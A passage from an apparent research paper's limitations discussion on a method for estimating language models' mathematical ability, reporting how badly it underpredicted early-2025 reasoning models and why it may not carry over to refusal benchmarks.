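The method badly underestimated the mathematical ability of models that reason at length before answering. The first such models among those being predicted dated from early 2025. Predictions for the five from that period were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text only halved the error. The study's measure of true ability also assumes that item difficulties stay fixed from one half-year to the next, so drift can distort it.

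None of the study's benchmarks tests refusal, and the method may not transfer easily to tests that do. A solution to a coding problem contains many decisions that a judge can compare, while a refusal may be one sentence long. The model's reasoning before a refusal might show how close it came to complying, but developers of closed models often withhold that text. A more direct option is to send each prompt many times. This makes an old benchmark hard again, but results are comparable only if they come from the same number of tries.
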